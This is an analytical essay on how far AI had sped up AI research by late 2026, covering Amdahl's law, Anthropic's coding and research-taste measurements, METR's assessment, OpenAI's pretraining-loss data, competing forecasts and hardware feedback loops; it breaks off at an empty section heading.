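In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps little if the rest runs at its old speed. The same is true of a research project. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

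speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

If half the work can't go any faster, the whole project can at most double in speed, even with infinitely fast AI. If a tenth of the work can't, the limit is tenfold. The table shows the speed-up for several combinations.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
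| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, making it even faster would barely speed up research, but extending it to 99% of the work would make research more than five times as fast as it was at 90%.

Charles Jones, who proposed the equation for discovery, calls the slow tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, as Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

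Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can move money from the tasks AI has made cheap to the tasks people still do. With unlimited AI, his model implies that

greatest speed-up = [1 ÷ (1 − p)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here p is the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The limit is Amdahl's when σ is 0 and the square of Amdahl's when σ is 0.5, as in Tadepalli's example of a hundredfold speed-up.

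In the same model, making AI 1% better at the tasks it already does speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of the research budget. If 40% of the budget goes to machines, progress speeds up by 0.4%. That share shrinks as machines get better at their existing tasks and grows when they take on new ones.

The sooner AI learns the remaining tasks, the less weak links will slow research. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Charles Jones's reasoning sensible but predicts far faster growth, because it expects automation to come earlier than he assumes.

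### Code and experiments

Writing code has changed the most. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%.

Claude's code has also improved. Many of Anthropic's staff thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

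AI can also run experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The faster program must still pass every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

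The size of these gains depends on how slow the program was at the start. METR's NanoGPT test started from a program that contestants had been improving for almost two years, and the best agent made it only about 1.5% faster. So the 52-fold result shows that Claude can quickly speed up code that has a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic points out that this doesn't mean Claude could make the company's own training runs 52 times faster.

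In a harder test, agents running on Claude had to design the experiments themselves. They worked on an AI safety problem: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Expected scores ranged from what the weak supervisor would achieve by itself to what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings with one another, and closed 97%.

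The agents took 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as long. But a company can run many agents at once and finish the 800 hours in a few days, which is still a large advantage. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result scored well in the experiment but didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people still had to find out whether it was useful.

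OpenAI describes a similar division of work. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, often with several agents working at once. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

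METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data from inside the company. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI sped up research mainly by helping people and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the institute. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building frontier models, so the test doesn't directly measure performance on AI R&D, but it does show that models with top benchmark scores can still fall short of that standard on real work.

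### A test of research taste

Research taste is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance which choice is right. Anthropic used finished research sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed several Claude models the session up to each of these moments and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

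Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher went wrong, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of winning. The result therefore doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

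Nobody knows how often each kind of moment comes up in ordinary research. Suppose a researcher goes wrong at one moment in ten. At the rates Anthropic found, Claude would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time:

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

Claude would win more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at over two thirds of all moments. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would therefore probably do worse. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to take it.

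Even these figures don't show how far Claude is from human level. Another researcher, given the same moments, would probably also beat the bad choices often and the good ones rarely. To measure the gap, Anthropic would have to compare Claude's scores with those of other researchers.

The comparison between models is more useful because they were tested on the same moments. There were only 129, so chance could move either score by about eight percentage points up or down. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The comparison also covers only small decisions within a session. A model could become good at finding the cause of a crash without being able to choose which research problem a team should spend the next year on.

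### From lines of code to research

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. More fundamentally, coding is only part of research.

Suppose that coding and everything else, such as planning, reading results and talking to colleagues, each make up half of a researcher's work. A simple formula for the researcher's output is then

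output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Under this formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project instead needed the two in fixed proportions, a researcher could use at most twice as much code, even if coding took no time, and most of the new code from an eightfold increase would be useless.

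Not all of the code is equally valuable. AI tends to write longer programs than people do. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Claude needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase is effectively fourfold, and the researcher's output doubles. If half of the remaining code hardly matters, output rises by only about 40%.

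Anthropic's October filing shows how unreliable lines of code can be as a measure of output. The company reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. By the same formula, that would mean output had risen 6.7-fold since 2024, up from 2.8-fold one quarter earlier. Unless the two figures count code differently, either engineers became more than twice as productive within three months or much of the extra code added little.

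AI also makes it worthwhile to do jobs that people would have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of work on its main projects.

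One way to try to avoid this problem is to ask staff directly about their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported a gain of only 50% and said they used Claude in 60% of their work.

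People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of 2026, and developers have had more practice with AI since then, but the trial shows that even experienced programmers can mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

METR also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions, their framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Polling 130 people helps with the sample size, but a larger group can still share the same bias. Anthropic itself expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below fourfold.

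Even a true fourfold gain for researchers would raise total research effort by only about 60% if compute makes up two thirds of the cost, as in the earlier estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. An eightfold rise in code, a fourfold gain for researchers and less than a doubling of research speed can therefore be roughly consistent.

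Anthropic has commercial reasons to present its AI as powerful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the company published its figures on code and research about a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Some observers wondered whether it was trying to create excitement before the sale. But Anthropic also published several results that make Claude look less impressive, including the 20% score in the test of research taste.

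### How much of the work Claude leads

Counting code doesn't distinguish an AI system that types what an engineer has planned from one that runs a project. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tries to measure this difference. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

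The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which can assess far more work than people would have time to read but may misjudge who directed it. If an engineer rejects three plans in a meeting and then asks Claude to carry out the fourth, a model given only the written request may credit Claude with too much. If this error is consistent, it would affect the 26% figure more than the change since February.

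The 26% figure can't be turned directly into a speed-up. If the work that Claude led took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But Claude also helps with the other 74%, which would raise the speed-up, and people spend time supervising the work it leads, which would lower it. The 26% might also consist mostly of easy tasks that never held up the rest.

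Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one. They could take a sample of projects, ask the people involved in each who made its main decisions, and compare the answers with the models' ratings.

### Checking the work

As AI writes more code, people have more to review. Suppose an engineer used to spend four days a week writing code and one day reviewing colleagues' code. If everyone's output rises eightfold and each line takes as long to review as before, the engineer now has eight days of reviewing to do each week. The team has to leave some code waiting, check it less carefully or let AI do some of the checking.

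Anthropic has automated part of its code review. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the codebase. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website.

This result is promising because the company's usual checks had missed all of these bugs, but it doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers. The test covered only bugs that people had missed, and a fair comparison would also count the bugs that people catch and Claude misses. Claude also now writes most of the code, so it may overlook its own mistakes when it reviews that code.

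Reviewing code also helps people understand how a system works, and they lose some of that understanding when they stop reviewing it. One Anthropic employee described having days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A company that also relies on AI to repair such failures can keep working quickly, but its staff become less able to judge whether the repairs are sound.

Other kinds of human work are also in short supply, including choosing what to pursue, because Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can follow up. Until recently, researchers could do some of this thinking while they coded, planning the next experiment as they wrote the code for the current one. If Claude writes the code in a few minutes, they have to set aside time for planning. Old records of how researchers spent their days may therefore understate how much of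 the work is choosing what to do.

### Whether AI can learn research taste

Anthropic is unsure whether today's training methods can produce good research taste. It also suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later gains, as it did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because people can write a good explanation of a joke in a minute, while it may take months to learn whether a research decision was right.

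AI will probably learn to make small research decisions first, because their results often arrive within hours and researchers at a large company make a great many of them. Anthropic's test also suggests a way to train models to make them. A company could show a model an unfinished session, ask for the next step and reward the answers that a judge prefers after seeing how the session ended. The method's weakness is that the judge sees only what happened after the researcher's choice and has to guess what would have happened after the model's choice.

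Large research decisions give AI far less to learn from than small ones. A company might choose between major new training methods a few times a year and need an expensive training run to test each choice. After ten years, it would have a few dozen examples, and luck would have affected many of the results. Human researchers develop taste from limited experience, with help from their colleagues and the history of their field. AI can read the same history, but current systems need far more examples than people do to learn many skills. If that remains true, people could still be making the large decisions long after AI has learned to make the small ones.

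AI could also get by with less taste where experiments are quick and use few chips, because a company can test every idea. It can't do that when each test takes a month and a large part of its chips. Poor taste would therefore slow AI research most in the largest experiments, where each decision also gives an AI system little to learn from.

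## How much AI had sped up AI research by late 2026

Surveys and counts of code describe how people at AI companies work, but they don't show how fast the companies' models are improving, which is what the loop is supposed to change. In the second half of 2026, METR tried to measure that speed from inside Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of its own progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

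According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

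The internal data mattered because companies use their models before they sell them, and never sell some of them. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most employees, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

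Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The table gives METR's estimates of the speed-up, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them.

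| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range, which extends down to almost no acceleration, comes from an assumption about how hard the test tasks are. Suppose a model solved 60% of a set of tasks and its successor solves 80%. That is a big improvement if the extra tasks are much harder than the earlier ones, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. Analysts have to assume some spread of difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the assumptions METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

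METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

The result also depends on the assumed start date of the faster growth. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that growth on its index had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5. If the change began with Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Opus 4.6 came only two months before Mythos Preview, so one strong model largely determined the higher estimate.

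*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that the newer unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This makes it less plausible that Mythos Preview was a single jump with ordinary progress before and after it, though someone who looked only at released models could still argue that it was.

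### What Anthropic withheld

METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a list of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

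Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in concluding "about twice as fast" from a disputed benchmark trend. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work.

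METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up below twofold. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though the company also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

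The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

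*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and the finding covers only one company for one year. Some bottlenecks also become visible only after the work around them has sped up, as human review did at Anthropic.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

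METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

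Karthik Tadepalli raised a different objection three weeks after the assessment came out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that some of the credit belongs to those chips. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

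Suppose AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive. With the same chips, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But the chips are worth more to the company because it has more ideas to test on them. If each extra chip costs as much as before, the company's best choice is to double its R&D compute too, which speeds up progress by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Progress is then twice as fast as it was originally, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from AI's help and 45% from the added compute.

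Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to compute and leaving 20% unexplained. If the total speed-up was twofold, AI without the extra chips would have made progress only about 1.36 times as fast.

The argument's main weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would test this inference. METR's public statements don't contradict it, because they rule out faster growth only in training compute, and most R&D compute goes to other things. One of METR's interviewees described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which is consistent with extra chips being valuable to the laboratory.

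AI's share of the credit would be larger if each extra chip cost Anthropic more than the last. The cost may rise steeply, because Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and customers. By Tadepalli's figures, though, AI's share rises from 55% to 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips, but AI's share would reach 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. These percentages are shares of what AI and compute contributed together. If a fifth of the acceleration had other causes, an 80% share would be 64% of the whole.

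A larger exponent for labour would bring the result closer to METR's, but company spending suggests a smaller one. AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.5. With an exponent of one third, AI's share of the acceleration would be only about 27%.

The two sides may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added chips because AI had produced so many ideas worth testing, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the ideas and the extra chips, since Anthropic would have had neither without it. But the software feedback loop assumes a fixed stock of hardware, so progress that depended on extra chips is not evidence for that loop, whatever led Anthropic to add them. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is therefore better for judging whether AI research can accelerate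 on software alone, even if the exact shares are uncertain.

A change in training methods could also explain the faster progress, without any contribution from AI researchers or extra chips. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared the companies' records on the public version of the index. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but had a similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Nostalgebraist therefore asked whether Anthropic had simply got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

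This account fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It also shows that a company can stay on a steeper trend line for a long time without AI doing much of its research. It doesn't rule out that AI became the main cause during 2026, as METR believes, but METR's reasons are redacted.

Faster progress on benchmarks may also depend on what companies train for. One of the four measures Epoch AI used to look for the earlier acceleration showed none. It was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it could be similarly biased towards the skills that companies train most.

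### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any training in reasoning or following instructions. This evidence doesn't depend on benchmarks. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that developers should use this measure of text prediction to compare models and set shared safety standards.

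The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss. To calculate it, researchers give a model some text it hasn't seen and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest of the calculation:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If it gives only 25%, its loss is 1.39. OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own codebase as the test. The table shows some of the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the probability each implies.

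| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

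Steady growth in compute would normally produce smaller and smaller improvements. In the scaling laws that Gundlach and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the minimum, so the loss falls by less each time. A sharp acceleration therefore needs either much faster growth in compute or better algorithms and data.

The timing of reasoning training is a poor explanation here. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce a model's loss, so OpenAI's record can't show the effect that nostalgebraist described at Anthropic, except perhaps indirectly, if reasoning models helped produce better training data.

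A more likely reason for much of the contrast is that the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. During those years, most of the company's progress came from the stages of training after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. If the company then returned to pretraining with larger runs, loss would fall much faster even if AI contributed nothing to the research. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

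The choice of training data could matter too. A developer that adds more code will get a model that predicts code better, whether or not it improves at anything else. Newer models may also have seen more code that resembles OpenAI's, including newer libraries and AI-written programs.

The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the results may not correct for this. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024, making the early part of the line too flat. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

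The figure of seven can't be compared with METR's figure of two, because a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining started to improve quickly again in 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason, because it doesn't include who or what found the improvements.

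### A faster pace or a self-sustaining one

Neither record shows self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even with fixed inputs. In both cases, the analysts compared a slower trend with a faster one. A year of noisy results is too short to distinguish a gradually accelerating trend from a steady one, and neither company's inputs stayed fixed during that year.

METR's figures do allow a rough check on the strength of the loop. At 1.9 times the old pace of 15.5 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026. Suppose that AI gave the company's researchers no help at the start of that year and made them 12 times as productive by the end, as the Slack polls suggest. The average gain per point is then

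ln 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.086

With labour's exponent at 0.55, each point would have raised research effort by a little under 5%. The loop would have needed a rise of about 15% by Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate, or about 7% if algorithms improve tenfold a year. The average falls short of both, even though the assumptions favour a strong loop, because staff already got some help from AI in 2025 and people tend to overestimate such help.

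But the average may not reflect a recent change. If productivity tripled over just the last five points, each point would have raised research effort by about 13%, which is close to the higher threshold and well above the lower one. Anthropic's index may also be scaled somewhat differently from the public one Cunningham and colleagues used. The published evidence is consistent with a loop that was still below the threshold on average and getting stronger, but it doesn't establish whether the loop had crossed it by October.

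### Forecasts from the same evidence

Ajeya Cotra drew a much more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If each normally contributes half of the growth in capability and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If software contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

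Research labour is in turn only one input to software progress. Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as experimental compute, so labour must have sped up by roughly the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that labour is now sped up perhaps tenfold, though this is very uncertain, and notes that the figure is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls.

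Tenfold here means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Greenblatt had used the same strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He considered even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

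Tadepalli's argument weakens Cotra's estimate. If Anthropic expanded its experimental compute as AI's help increased, researchers would have to be only two to three times as productive to make software progress two to three times as fast. The poll results would then be far too high, which wouldn't be surprising because respondents voted by emoji.

Cotra expects AI to speed researchers up more as it improves. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, made a simpler projection from Anthropic's estimates of the share of its R&D that Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend covers only six months, in which the share rose from under 1% to 26%, and the first quarter of the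 work was probably easier to hand over than the last quarter will be.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the earliest of their forecasts gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

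Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts differ on whether the speed-up will compound from one generation of AI to the next. Cotra's extrapolation depends on this, and the AI Futures Project's short timelines depend on something close to it. Erdil has doubted that a software explosion would increase efficiency more than tenfold, and has argued that AI companies lack the data to train models on much of what professionals do. On his view, AI could greatly speed up well-specified work while research is still held back by work that is less well specified.

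The three years to October 2029 will bring six years of progress at the old rate if Anthropic keeps its current pace, and 28 years of progress if the pace doubles every year. METR could start to tell which is happening by repeating its assessment in late 2027, if the benchmarks are still hard enough. Anthropic's index would rise by about 30 points over the year if the pace stayed the same and by about 60 if it doubled.

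## When the loop must include chips, electricity and the wider economy

If AI can't keep speeding up its own research on a fixed stock of chips, it might still do so by getting more computing power. It could design better chips, help build more of them, or earn the money to buy them. The loop would then depend on factories, power stations and markets, which change more slowly than software.

### Two loops through hardware

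*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI would do the research that makes each chip better. It would take over the thinking work in the research departments of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. Better chips would train and run better AI, which would do more chip research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots would make more chips. Robots would mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and AI trained on the new chips would design better robots.

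Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can record their own staff at work. Chip engineers mostly work for other companies, pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and have to test ideas in the physical world. Chip production would probably come last, since it needs robots that can do a very wide range of jobs.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives very rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI did all the work in it. The table adds Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the delays and of how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency).

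| Loop | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Main delay | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | About three months to train a model | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | 65% | Many months to make enough new chips | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | 80% | Years to build a factory | 10^5-fold on Earth |

The 50% for software reflects a return to research, r, of around 1 or slightly higher. For chip technology, Forethought started from an r of about 5 for all spending on hardware research. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to about 3. Better chips let companies train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it, which might double r to about 6. Forethought then cut r to about 4 because the easy improvements will run out, and lowered it further because some experts think current chip technology is close to fundamental limits. It still expected r to be comfortably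 above 1.

The cut from 5 to 3 may be too small, because it assumes that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of laboratory work. If chip researchers need a factory trial for every serious idea, a thousand times as many automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for trials.

The argument for chip production is simpler. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, the loop is exactly at the threshold, and any improvement in the robots pushes it above. Scarce materials could pull it below, though Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. But the 80% applies only after robots can do all the work. While people still have to do some of it, doubling the robots won't double the output.

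When several loops run together, Forethought adds up their values of r. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% for all three loops. These odds would be higher if the loops were independent, since the chance that at least one of software and chip technology was strong enough alone would then already be 82.5%. Forethought expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent, because all of them weaken if extra intelligence does little for research. Its estimates also leave out regulation and other human decisions, which would lower the overall odds further.

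### What AI has contributed to chip design

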